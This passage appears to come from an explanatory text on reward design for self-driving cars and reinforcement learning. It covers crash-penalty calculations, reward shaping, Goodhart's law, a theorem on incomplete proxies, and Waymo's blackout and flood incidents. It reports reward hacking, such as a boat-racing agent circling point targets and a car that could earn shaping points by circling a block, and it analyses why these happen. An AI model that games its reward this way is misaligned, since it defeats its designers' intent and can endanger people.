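| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

In the city-driving task, the car earned points equal to its speed in km/h every tenth of a second. At 60 km/h it earned 60 points each time, so the 100-point penalty for hitting a pedestrian cancelled about a sixth of a second of driving. A crash also ended the trip, which discouraged crashing somewhat because the car could earn no more points. But a car certain to crash halfway through the trip would still score higher by driving than by staying parked.

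These were research projects in simulators, and one of the seven was a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. Knox and colleagues also had to assume some details, such as a 1 km trip where a paper gave no length, and they ignored discounting. They expect other assumptions to change the numbers but not the overall result. That seems right for the city-driving task, where the crash scores 16,900 points higher.

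### The indifference test

Passing the parked-car check is not enough, because a reward function can score a certain crash below staying parked and still accept far too much risk. The next check finds the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same. If p is the chance of arriving and G is the score for a whole trip, the two are equal when

p × G(arrive) + (1 − p) × G(crash) = G(parked)

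Suppose a 10 km trip scores +100 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing halfway. If p is the probability of arriving, driving and staying parked have the same expected score when 100p − 50(1 − p) = 0. This gives p = 1/3, or two crashes for every arrival. Those three trips cover 10 + 5 + 5 = 20 km, so the car crashes once per 10 km. By this score, any car that crashes less often than that should drive rather than stay parked.

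Suppose the designers want to allow only one crash per million km. The trip that ends in the crash uses 5 km, which leaves 999,995 km, or 99,999.5 successful trips. Those trips earn 9,999,950 points, so the crash penalty must be about 10 million points, instead of 50, to cancel them out.

Knox and colleagues ran this test on the two reward functions that had passed the parked-car check. For the intersection in the table, driving broke even at about five successful crossings per crash, or one crash every 0.11 km. Measuring by distance makes crashes look very frequent on a task only 20 m long, but one crash in six attempts is still unacceptable. The other reward function, for driving through a crowd, broke even at about 1 km per crash. For comparison, they estimated the crash rate of a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. Even under the stricter reward function, driving broke even at 2,000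 times that rate, and none of the nine reward functions required safer driving than the teenager's.

Researchers have since tried many formulas, but the basic method has changed less. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that most of the papers they reviewed still added separate terms together, often with hand-tuned weights. None of the papers adjusted the reward function to the driving context, such as weather or road type. In many, a collision carried the same penalty whether the car scraped something at low speed or hit a pedestrian at high speed. The only method they found for validating a reward function was the set of eight checks. The review did not repeat the parked-car calculation for newer papers, so it doesn't show whether they would do better.

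The size of each term in a plain sum already works as a weight, so Abouelazm and colleagues aren't quite right when they also object that a plain sum gives safety the same weight as progress. The reward function for driving through a crowd was a plain sum that subtracted 0.1 points per time step and 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) points for a collision at v metres per second. At 10 m/s, the penalty for a collision is about a million times the penalty for a tenth of a second's delay.

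### Why a large penalty can keep a beginner parked

Suppose a learner crashes on half its trips at first. With a penalty of 50, its average trip is worth 25 points, so driving beats staying parked and the car keeps practising. With a penalty of 10 million, its average trip is worth about −5 million, so staying parked is the right choice at its present level of skill. But a parked car gets no driving experience, so its skill never improves. Staying parked is a local optimum, meaning that every small change to the policy scores worse, although a very different policy would score much better.

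This is an argument for lenient penalties, but Knox and colleagues reply that a lenient penalty stops working as the car improves. Once the car crashes on only one trip in 1,000, its average score with a penalty of 50 is 99.85, and never crashing would add just 0.15 points. If the score also rewards speed, saving a little time could easily add more than that.

So the useful training penalty depends on how well the car drives, but the harm done by a crash does not. Knox and colleagues propose setting the true penalty based on the level of risk people would accept on real roads, then training with a smaller penalty that gradually rises to the true one. In the 10 km example, a car that crashes on a fraction q of its trips still finds driving worthwhile if the penalty is below 100(1 − q)/q. That limit is 100 points for the beginner, 99,900 for a car that crashes once in 1,000 trips, and about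 10 million for one that crashes once in 100,000. Designers can also start with a policy that already drives fairly well, so that the learner skips the stage of crashing on every other trip.

Both answers are plausible, but the 2021 paper did not test them. It says that future work still needs to show that cars can learn from a reward function that passes the checks.

### Reward shaping and its loopholes

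Even with the right penalty, a reward given only at the end of a 10 km trip teaches very little to an untrained system, which may never get there. Designers therefore add reward shaping, which is extra reward for behaviour that usually helps. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers did this. Some gave points for overtaking, or deducted points for leaving the centre of the lane or changing lanes. One penalised having the turn signal on. Eight of the 10 papers they examined closely used shaping, and none of the eight described which part of the reward was the goal and which was shaping.

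Suppose the designers add 20 points for each kilometre of the 10 km trip. A crash halfway now scores 100 − 50 = 50, which is more than the car gets for staying parked. The original numbers correctly ranked the crash below staying parked, and the extra points reversed that order. If the car earns the extra points for any distance driven, even when it gets no closer to its destination, it can also collect them forever by circling the block. Researchers call exploiting such a loophole reward hacking or specification gaming. Knox and colleagues think it is unfair to blame the learner with these names, because it has correctly optimised a flawed score.

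"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" suggests looking for a loophole by taking a trip in which the car did something undesirable, changing it just enough to remove that behaviour, and scoring both versions. If the original scores higher, there is probably a loophole. The paper found nothing as blatant as endless circling in the driving papers it reviewed, perhaps because the designers had noticed such behaviour and adjusted the reward. It did find a milder case, in which a simulated racing car failed to take the best line around the track, partly because its reward function encouraged it to stay in the middle.

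In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to give hints without changing which policy is best. The designers assign each state a number called its potential, Φ (phi). When the car moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Let the potential be 20 points for each kilometre of progress along the route. With the discount factor γ at 1, the car gains 20 points for each kilometre forwards, loses 20 for each kilometre backwards, and gains nothing overall from driving round the block. When the trip ends, however it ends, the potential drops to 0 and the car loses everything it has gained from the hints. A car that crashes halfway gains 100 points on the way, loses them at the crash and receives the penalty of 50, so it scores −50. A car that arrives gains 200, loses 200 and receives the 100 for arriving, so it scores 100. Every trip scores what it would have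 scored without the hints, but a car that is still learning gets useful feedback all along the route.

The proof works for any potential. Over a whole trip, each state's potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and these cancel, leaving only the first and last states:

total shaping = γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

where T is the number of steps. The last potential is 0, so the total is −Φ(first state), which doesn't depend on anything the car does. Every policy's expected return from a given starting point shifts by the same amount, and their order stays the same.

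This guarantee covers which policy is best, but a learner may not find that policy in the time available, and a badly chosen potential can misdirect its search for a long time. Potential-based shaping also preserves any mistakes in the original reward, so a crash penalty that is too small will still be too small with the hints added.

Whether something is a hint can depend on what the designers want. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend penalising a car when it collides, and also continuously when it comes too close to a collision. If the designers care only about collisions, the penalty for getting too close is shaping, and it could make the car too timid. But if they also think a near miss harms the people it frightens, it belongs in the true reward.

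### Designing rewards by trial and error

Most designers choose a reward function, train a policy with it, look at the result and adjust the numbers. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% said they had used trial and error for their most recent reward function.

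To see how well this works, Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, an hour each to solve a small task. A simulated creature lives on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to maximize the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They earned $40, plus $10 if their creature finished in the top ten.

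Just over half of them (53%) submitted a reward function that failed to express the task: for at least some positions of the food and water, the policy that earned the most reward was not the best one for avoiding hunger. One participant reasoned that the best state was to be neither hungry nor thirsty and gave it 1 point, with 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. The best policy under these rewards is to drink forever, even though the ranking of the four states looks sensible. A creature that stays at the water and keeps drinking collects 0.3 on every step, while one that goes to eat risks a long, thirsty walk back at −1 per step.

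That participant had judged each state separately, but the learner adds the rewards up over time. Of the 30 experts, 83% described ranking the states this way, while only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. Almost all (97%) used shaping, although every available algorithm could have learned from the simplest reward, 1 point for each step without hunger.

Trial and error can also produce a reward function that suits only the algorithm used to test it. Booth and colleagues looked at 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and ended with one that worked at least for the easiest layouts. For 15 of them (68%), an earlier attempt did much better than the final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. Counting all 15 as cases of overfitting is fairly generous, since a designer who needs only one algorithm might not care about the other two.

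The researchers' computer experiments are stronger evidence. They trained learners on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the creature avoided hunger. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.07 with the old one, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. The discount factor is arguably part of the task, so some change in the ranking is expected. But the learning rate only affects how fast the learner adjusts its estimates, and changing it still gave a correlation of 0.11.

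This was one toy task, and an hour is not long. Driving still ought to be harder, because the participants in this task had only four numbers to choose and knew exactly how the researchers would measure success.

One safeguard is to judge the resulting behaviour by tests that are not part of the reward. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) did this in a study where 14 robotics experts designed rewards for simplified driving over four rounds. The study counted seven kinds of violation, including collisions, leaving the track and stopping.

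More recent systems automate the trial and error. A language model writes several reward functions as code, the system trains a policy with each, and the model revises the code based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports one run in which eight reward functions for a simulated robot that had to press a button produced success rates from 0% to 89%. The paper compares six of these automated methods on simulated robots, though not on cars. It also tests 30 design choices, such as how to summarise results for the language model, and finds that only four clearly help.

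High scores did not always mean good behaviour. On two tasks, walking and crawling with a humanoid robot, nine of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, but the raters, two of the paper's authors, judged all nine unnatural. A hand-written program earned a comparable score by hopping while facing backwards. In another task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. With only two raters, the study is small, but the force on the arm doesn't depend on their opinion. Automation can test more reward functions than a person could, but choosing among them still requires a correct standard.

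### Can one number express every task?

Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) write in *Goals and the Structure of Experience* that most reinforcement learning assumes the reward hypothesis, which states that designers can express any goal as maximizing the expected total of some suitably chosen reward. They add that recent theoretical work suggests this is not true of every meaningful goal.

The indifference test assumes that if driving can end in either a crash or an arrival, some crash probability makes it exactly as good as staying parked. This assumption is known in utility theory as continuity. Some people would reject it because they think no amount of convenience justifies any added chance of killing a person, and no finite crash penalty represents their view. A rulebook with safety at the top does represent it, but since every trip carries some risk, that rulebook would keep the car parked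 unless its top rule ignored risks below some threshold. People who accept driving at all seem to have accepted some rate of exchange between convenience and the risk of killing someone.

Some goals also depend on history. Suppose a delivery robot meets people in two corridors, A and B. Its designers want it to pass them on the same side in both, so that people know what to expect, but either side is fine. "Always left" and "always right" should therefore score equally, and both should score higher than any mixture. Let the rewards be a(L) and a(R) for passing on the left and right in corridor A, and b(L) and b(R) in corridor B. The consistent policies score a(L) + b(L) and a(R) + b(R). The inconsistent ones score a(L) + b(R) and a(R) + b(L). The two consistent scores have the same sum as the two inconsistent scores, so the consistent policies can't both score higher than both inconsistent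 ones, whatever rewards the designers choose.

Abel and colleagues published similar counterexamples in 2021. In this case the designers would lose little by choosing a side and rewarding the robot for keeping left. But the same difficulty affects ordinary driving. At a stop sign, a car that has stopped and then moved off may cross the line at the same speed as a car that slowed down but never stopped. If the reward depends only on what is happening at that instant, both cars get the same reward.

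A reward machine solves this problem by keeping a record of what has happened. It is a small set of states with rules for moving between them, and the reward depends on the machine's state as well as the car's. For the stop sign, the machine starts in "has not stopped" and moves to "has stopped" when the car comes to rest at the line. Crossing the line could then add 10 points if the machine is in "has stopped" and subtract 100 if it is in "has not stopped". For the delivery robot, the machine would record which side of corridor A the robot used. This is the same solution as remembering that a police officer has taken charge of an intersection, except that here the memory also determines the reward.

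*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) tested reward machines whose transitions depend on temporal-logic formulas like those for traffic law. In one task, a simulated agent had to pick up a key and then open a door. On the largest grid, agents took 27 steps on average when trained with a reward machine and 926 when trained without one. The machine could also give points for picking up the key, so some of this improvement may have come from those points rather than from the machine's memory.

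A second task shows that a policy trained with a reward machine can still settle for a smaller reward. A cart had to balance a pole while moving to region A and then to region B. It earned 2 points per step after reaching A and 10 per step in B, but some of the trained policies stayed near A and kept collecting the 2 points. The researchers added a second machine that ended the attempt if the cart stayed on A's side for too long. After that, all ten training runs produced policies that reached B.

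Gómez Ruiz and colleagues also trained a simulated car to avoid collisions, drive fast and prefer the right-hand lane on a highway, aims that often conflict. With the reward machine, they could withhold the reward for speed when the car was too close to another vehicle, which a simple sum of separate terms for speed and collisions would not do. But they still had to choose how many points each event was worth, and changing the penalty for staying out of the right lane changed how often the car used that lane.

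## Why a fixed objective fails in unforeseen situations

Objectives written in advance are often said to fail because the world is unpredictable. Whether that is true depends on the kind of unpredictability.

Suppose a taxi can reach a railway station by a main road in 10 minutes or by a lane in 6, and its only objective is to minimise expected travel time. On one trip in five, a delivery van blocks the lane and adds 15 minutes. The lane therefore takes 6 + 0.2 × 15 = 9 minutes on average, so the taxi should use it. If the van were there on 30% of trips, the average would be 10.5 minutes and the taxi should use the main road. The designers don't have to change the objective in either case, because an expected value already includes every outcome, weighted by how often it happens.

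When conditions vary by chance, a fixed plan can do worse than one that responds to what the car sees. If the car can see from the turning whether the van is there, it can take the lane when it is clear and the main road when it isn't, which averages 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 10 = 6.8 minutes. A car that always takes the lane averages 9 minutes, and one that always takes the main road averages 10. The objective ranks these three strategies correctly.

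Chance can still cause trouble if the objective is a proxy, meaning a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. Suppose the passenger's train leaves in 12 minutes and the car can't see the van from the turning. The lane is quicker on average, but taking it makes the passenger miss the train one time in five. If the objective had been to catch the train, the car would have chosen the main road. The two objectives favor different routes only because travel times vary. If they never varied, the quickest route would also be the best for catching the train.

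The objective is still right when nobody knows how often the van blocks the lane. The lane is the better choice if the van blocks it on fewer than about 27% of trips. If the designers wrote 20% into the software and the true figure is 40%, the car loses 2 minutes per trip. But that is a mistake about the environment dynamics, and a car that records its trips can correct it.

A fixed objective fails when an unforeseen event matters for a reason the objective leaves out. Other unforeseen events may cause no such failure. If a tree falls across the lane, for example, the car loses time turning round, and the objective already measures lost time.

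### The flooded lane

Suppose the van is gone, but heavy rain has flooded a dip in the lane. The car can get to the station in 8 minutes by driving slowly through the water, but there is a 2% chance that it stalls and loses an hour, so the average is 8 + 0.02 × 60 = 9.2 minutes. The main road still takes 10 minutes, so the car drives into the water. The objective counts a stall only as a delay, so a passenger trapped in a flooded car counts the same as one stuck in traffic for an hour.

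Better optimisation doesn't help. Suppose an improved planner finds a path through the shallowest water and cuts the lane's average time to 8.5 minutes. The lane's advantage over the main road grows from 0.8 minutes to 1.5, so entering the flood scores even better under the car's objective. A worse planner that overestimated the lane's time by a minute, at 10.2 minutes, would have chosen the main road by luck.

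The obvious fix is to add a flood penalty, such as 30 minutes for entering standing water. The flooded lane now scores 39.2, and the car takes the main road. A week later, the water has drained, and residents are on foot in the lane, shovelling mud out of their houses. Driving slowly past them takes 8 minutes. The car picks the lane again because the flood penalty is now zero and nothing in the objective covers the people.

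The new term also has a fixed weight. If an accident raises the main road's time to 45 minutes, the car will drive through the flood, because 39.2 is less than 45. For a commuter, driving through the flood is clearly the wrong choice. For a passenger having a heart attack, it might be worth the risk even if the main road took only 30 minutes, but the car would then take the main road. No single penalty is right for both passengers. The designers could make the weight depend on the passenger's condition, but only if they thought of this in advance.

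Fixed objectives fail because they are incomplete, not just because they are fixed. An objective that gave the right score in every possible state, accounting for the depth of the water, the people on foot and the passenger's health, would never need to change, however unpredictable the world was. Unpredictability makes a complete objective much harder to write because the designers have to think of more things beforehand.

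### Goodhart's law

In dry weather, travel time was a decent proxy for a good trip, but it stopped being one during the flood. A proxy can also fail because somebody optimises it. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Suppose engineers use hard braking as a measure of danger because human drivers usually brake hard after a near miss. If they then score a car on how rarely it brakes hard, the car can improve its score by leaving more room, which is what they want, or by braking gently when a child runs into the road, even if nothing about the street has changed.

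*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives examples of rewards that can encourage unintended behavior. OpenAI rewarded a learning system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system circled the targets that gave points without ever finishing the race. A repair shop that pays its mechanics for each completed repair encourages them to tell customers that repairs are needed. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving.

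Economists suggest paying teachers a fixed salary, even though test scores are easy to measure, because teachers paid for scores may neglect what the tests don't measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the same reasoning to driving. Designers can reward a car fairly well for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but they can't reliably reward it for making room for other drivers. A strong reward for speed may then outweigh the weak one for cooperation, so it can be better to reward speed less than they could.

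These are faults in the reward. A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. This failure, called goal misgeneralisation, has different causes.

### A theorem about omitted attributes

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) built a simple model to find out when an incomplete objective is bound to do harm. The model describes the state of the world as a list of L attributes. The human's utility U rises with each attribute, but the attributes compete for limited resources. Each attribute also has a floor below which it can't fall. The designers give the robot a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps raising the proxy's value toward its maximum, or without end if there is no maximum.

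Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and U is the sum of the four. Limited attention means that the squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers score the system only on revenue and engagement. Here is one possible path, with invented starting values and a floor of 0 for each attribute:

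| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system does what its designers hoped, and U rises from 16 to 20. U then falls below 16. The proxy rises throughout, so someone who watched only the proxy would never notice the decline.

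Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its proxy objective ends at its minimum value. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute a little and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes.

This isn't necessarily a disaster, because the floor may be tolerable. Their main theorem gives the conditions for a loss of any size. Take a car with two attributes, punctuality p and safety margin m, which share a budget: p + m can't exceed 10. Each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before:

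U = −e⁻ᵖ − e⁻ᵐ

If the proxy includes only punctuality, the robot moves units from m to p, and m can go below zero because zero is just a reference point on the scale. U starts at about −0.01, with p = 5 and m = 5. It falls to −1 at p = 10 and m = 0, to −148 at p = 15 and m = −5, and to about −22,000 at p = 20 and m = −10. Each step adds 5 units of punctuality, but the human gains less from them each time and loses far more from the drop in m.

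The theorem requires that, for any level of utility u, the states that are both possible and at least as good as u form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. In other words, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. If this holds, then for any incomplete proxy and any level u, however low, optimising the proxy eventually takes utility below u, whatever algorithm the robot uses, provided an omitted attribute can fall low enough.

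If the floor isn't low enough, the damage is limited. In the car example, a floor of m = 0 keeps U from falling much below −1. The condition about compact sets can fail too. If U were p + m, a unit of punctuality would always make up for a lost unit of margin, and U would stay at 10 however far the robot went. The theorem's converse also holds, so without compactness there is some incomplete proxy, and some way of optimising it, for which utility keeps returning to at least some fixed level.

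The result also changes if the robot leaves the omitted attributes alone, because any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a gain in utility. But in the recommender example such a system could do nothing, because keeping diversity and well-being at 7 each leaves no resources for more revenue or engagement. It is also hard to build a robot that avoids affecting many things that nobody has written down.

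People could also replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. This alone doesn't guarantee a gain, since a wasteful robot could destroy a lot of well-being for a tiny increase in revenue before anyone reacted. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, giving up omitted attributes only to get more of those in the proxy. The designers build the proxy from the attributes that currently add the most utility for the resources they use. At the start of the recommender example, these are revenue and engagement, so the proxy is right for a while. By the midway point, all four attributes add equal utility for the resources they use, and the designers should stop the system there. This approach works only if people can respond faster than the system changes things and can observe well-being, even though they couldn't put it in the score.

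The model is deterministic and its attributes never change, yet the proxy still fails. So an objective can fail even in a completely predictable world if it leaves something out and the robot optimizes it far enough. In the flooded lane, by contrast, the objective failed on a single trip because rain made an omitted outcome matter that hadn't mattered before. The theorem is probably more relevant to a company that tunes its fleet to the same score for years.

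### What fills the gaps in a contract

Employers have the same problem as robot designers. An ideal contract would specify the worker's reward for every action in every situation. Economists call this a complete contingent contract, but real contracts fall far short of it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a seemingly complete promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, which doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

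Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list several reasons why contracts have gaps, most of which also apply to rewards. People fail to think of a case, or decide that covering it isn't worthwhile. A contract may depend on something a court can't verify, just as a reward may depend on something engineers don't know how to implement. People also leave gaps on purpose, expecting to fill them when they know more. They conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", which seems right for any task outside a very controlled setting.

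Human contracts work despite their gaps because law, social pressure and conscience help fill them. Suppose a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and someone puts a vase in its path after it is deployed. If its reward covers only boxes, it will knock the vase over. A person paid by the box would walk around it, even if the contract didn't mention vases. If she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or get a bad reputation, and she would probably feel ashamed. Lawyers would say the contract has an implied term about the vase. Courts and custom supply such terms, and both sides know this when they sign.

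Adding "don't break vases" to a robot's reward would only address another situation the designer had thought of. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that if the boxes the robot is carrying hold medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody will care about the vase. But the vase might be sacred to those patients, who might believe that breaking it would make their recovery less likely. A human worker can often tell which case she is in, and can ask when she can't.

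Much of contract theory is about stopping workers from pursuing their own interests at their employer's expense. A robot has no such interests, which should make the problem easier. But unlike a worker, it has no reputation to protect and no sense of shame, so only the written terms guide its behavior.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that a robust solution will need robots that can predict which actions a community would judge wrongful in a given context, and penalize those actions when they plan. They consider writing the norms into the robot directly to be as impossible as writing a complete contract. They propose this as a research agenda and don't test it. Inverse reward design fills some of the gaps in a written objective differently, by having the robot treat its written reward as evidence about what its designers wanted.

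### The San Francisco blackout

During the blackout of December 2025, Waymo's cars had a rule for dead traffic lights that worked thousands of times, but their requests for human confirmation caused trouble. Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing with California's utilities regulator. Lights started going out around noon on 20 December, and the cars had no notable problems for the first few hours. Requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended service at about 5:55 p.m.

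Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. A single car could stop several times, so the figure of more than 1,500 stalled cars in some accounts is wrong. Not all the stops were at dead traffic lights, and after over 96% of the 1,593 stops, the car drove on by itself.

San Francisco's transportation authority, SFCTA, reported that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. City staff called Waymo's emergency-responder hotline 31 times and once waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

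A queue of requests for remote assistance can grow very quickly. Suppose assistants can answer 20 requests a minute. If 15 arrive each minute, hardly any cars wait. If 25 arrive, the queue grows by 5 every minute, so after an hour it holds 300 requests and a new one waits 15 minutes. It is sensible to have cars request help when their software is uncertain, and this works well when the requests come at different times, but a blackout causes hundreds of cars to request help at once.

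A shortage of assistants may not fully explain the delays. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants for about 3,000 cars, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The 7,000 crossings in 11 hours averaged about 11 a minute, so even if the cars had asked for help at every crossing, 70 assistants could have spent over six minutes on each request. This estimate is rough because the requests bunched together in the evening, the assistants also served other cities, and some may have been off duty. Still, it is consistent with the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith's speculation, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. In such a jam, the order in which assistants free the cars matters.

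On this evidence, the support system failed. Waymo says its cars recognised the dead traffic lights in the vast majority of cases, so perception wasn't the main problem, and the four-way-stop rule was sound. The instruction to wait for an answer is harder to judge, because it stayed the same during the blackout while the consequences of waiting changed. Waiting a minute at an intersection does little harm on a normal day, but waiting can do great harm when a fire truck is behind the car and the answer takes much longer.

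Experts disagreed about the remedy. William Riggs, an engineering professor, argued that the cars could have avoided the jams if Waymo had let them proceed without the extra check (Mass Transit, *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*, 2026). Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, wanted the government to require backup remote operations (Cyprus Mail). Waymo's changes were closer to what Riggs suggested. A Waymo director said the company can now mark a region as blacked out, so cars there don't have to ask for help at dead traffic lights (Wang, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026).

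This gives each car information it lacked, since a car that detects one dead light can't tell whether the whole district has lost power. But it mainly addresses the situation that has already happened. Police were directing traffic at some intersections during the blackout, and a car that sends fewer queries may need to be better at detecting the officers. After an earthquake, the lights might be out and the road damaged too. "If this had been an earthquake, it would have been a problem," the engineer Philip Koopman said, according to Cyprus Mail.

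### Waymo's cars and floodwater

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into floodwater in San Antonio, Texas, and the water swept it into Salado Creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, in its report to NHTSA, described the defect as a tendency on faster roads to slow down but not stop for a lane that may be too flooded to cross.

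The car had detected the water, so perception worked at least partly. The record doesn't show what went wrong after that. The objective may have penalized entering deep water too lightly, as in the lane example. The software may have predicted that the car would get through at low speed, a mistake about the environment dynamics. Or it may have followed a rule to slow down that suited shallow water. Waymo left the report's cause section blank, though in the school-bus recall it had named the two requirements that conflicted.

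Waymo could apply its first remedy without knowing the cause. On the day of the accident, it restricted where and when its cars could drive, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads that might flood. In the lane example, this would mean closing the lane on the map whenever heavy rain is likely. The car could keep its faulty objective because it would be unable to choose the lane. But this remedy requires knowing which roads flood and when. A month later, on 20 May, another empty Waymo car got stuck on a flooded street in Atlanta. Either the restrictions didn't cover that street at that time or they didn't work, and the public accounts don't show which. Waymo was still developing its final remedy when it filed the recall report.

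On 18 November 2026, a storm dropped 2.31 inches of rain on downtown San Francisco, the most for that date since 1918. The mayor counted at least five Waymo cars stuck on flooded streets, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). One passenger's car stopped at a flooded intersection, and Waymo's staff tried for half an hour before they managed to move it remotely to the right-hand lane. Waymo had followed the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road, but it didn't suspend the service until about 11 a.m.

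Waymo's public statements didn't give a cause for any of the San Francisco stops, so it is unclear whether the cars had become too cautious about water, the opposite of their April mistake. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded streets* (2026) described them as "seemingly unable (or unwilling)" to drive through it, and CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* described one car as disabled. If the cars judged the water too deep and stopped, they may have perceived it correctly but chosen a poor place to stop. If the water disabled them, they had repeated the April mistake.

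Five days later, with more storms forecast, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service at 4 a.m., before the worst of the weather. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) quotes the company as writing, "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads." Here people used the off switch from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model instead of leaving the judgement to the cars. It worked as a precaution partly because the forecast gave Waymo several days to discuss the storms with the mayor, whereas the car in San Antonio had only the time between detecting the water and reaching it.

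## Learning values from reward without a model of the environment

If a taxi's estimate of how often a van blocks the lane is wrong, the taxi can correct it by recording its trips. In model-free reinforcement learning, the taxi doesn't need that estimate. It predicts how much reward will follow each action, tries the action and corrects the prediction.

### Temporal-difference learning

In the duck chase, waiting was worth 6.2 at the start and 8 after one step. Suppose a car estimates the first value at 5. It waits one step, receives a reward of −1, and is now in a state that it values at 8. This gives it a better estimate for the start: −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2. The old estimate was 1.2 too low, and the car can raise it before it has crossed the intersection.

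This method, called temporal-difference learning, corrects the estimate for one state using the next reward and the estimate for the next state. The gap of 1.2 is the temporal-difference error. The main alternative, Monte Carlo learning, waits until the trip ends and uses the return the car actually received. Temporal-difference learning can use unfinished trips, but errors in one estimate spread to others. If the car had wrongly valued the second state at 3, it would have calculated −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7 and lowered its estimate for the first state, which was already too low.

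Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, applies the idea to actions. The car keeps a number Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. When it takes that action, receives the reward r and arrives in a new state s′, it changes the number:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest of the car's estimates for the actions a′ available in the new state s′, which is what it expects if it makes the best choice from there. If the trip has ended, there is no next state and this term is zero. As before, γ discounts the future. The expression in square brackets is the temporal-difference error, which is the new evidence minus the old estimate. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves toward the new evidence. At 0 the estimate never changes, and at 1 the new evidence replaces it completely.

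### Where the probabilities go

Designers who knew the environment dynamics could calculate the same values without driving anywhere. They would solve this equation:

Q(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

The sum is over every possible next state s′, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′. The brackets contain the same reward and next-state value as in Q-learning. But the Q-learning update has no sum or probabilities, because it uses only the next state that occurred.

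A car can learn the value of overtaking from one outcome at a time because each outcome occurs on the road about as often as its probability implies. Suppose that completing an overtake earns 3 points, a crash loses 20 points, and 5% of attempts end in a crash. A planner calculates the expected value as 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × (−20) = 1.85. A car that overtakes many times gets 3 on about 95 of every 100 attempts and −20 on about five, which also averages 1.85. The car's software doesn't need to contain the 5% crash rate, because that rate already determines how often the car corrects its estimate toward 3 or toward −20.

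For a problem with a finite number of states and actions, Q-learning provably reaches the right values if the car keeps trying every action in every state and lowers its learning rate at a suitable pace. No real car can meet the first condition, because it would have to steer into the truck repeatedly. A car with a camera rarely sees the same image twice, so designers replace the table of numbers with a neural network that gives similar states similar values. The proof doesn't cover such networks in general.

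### Learning to overtake

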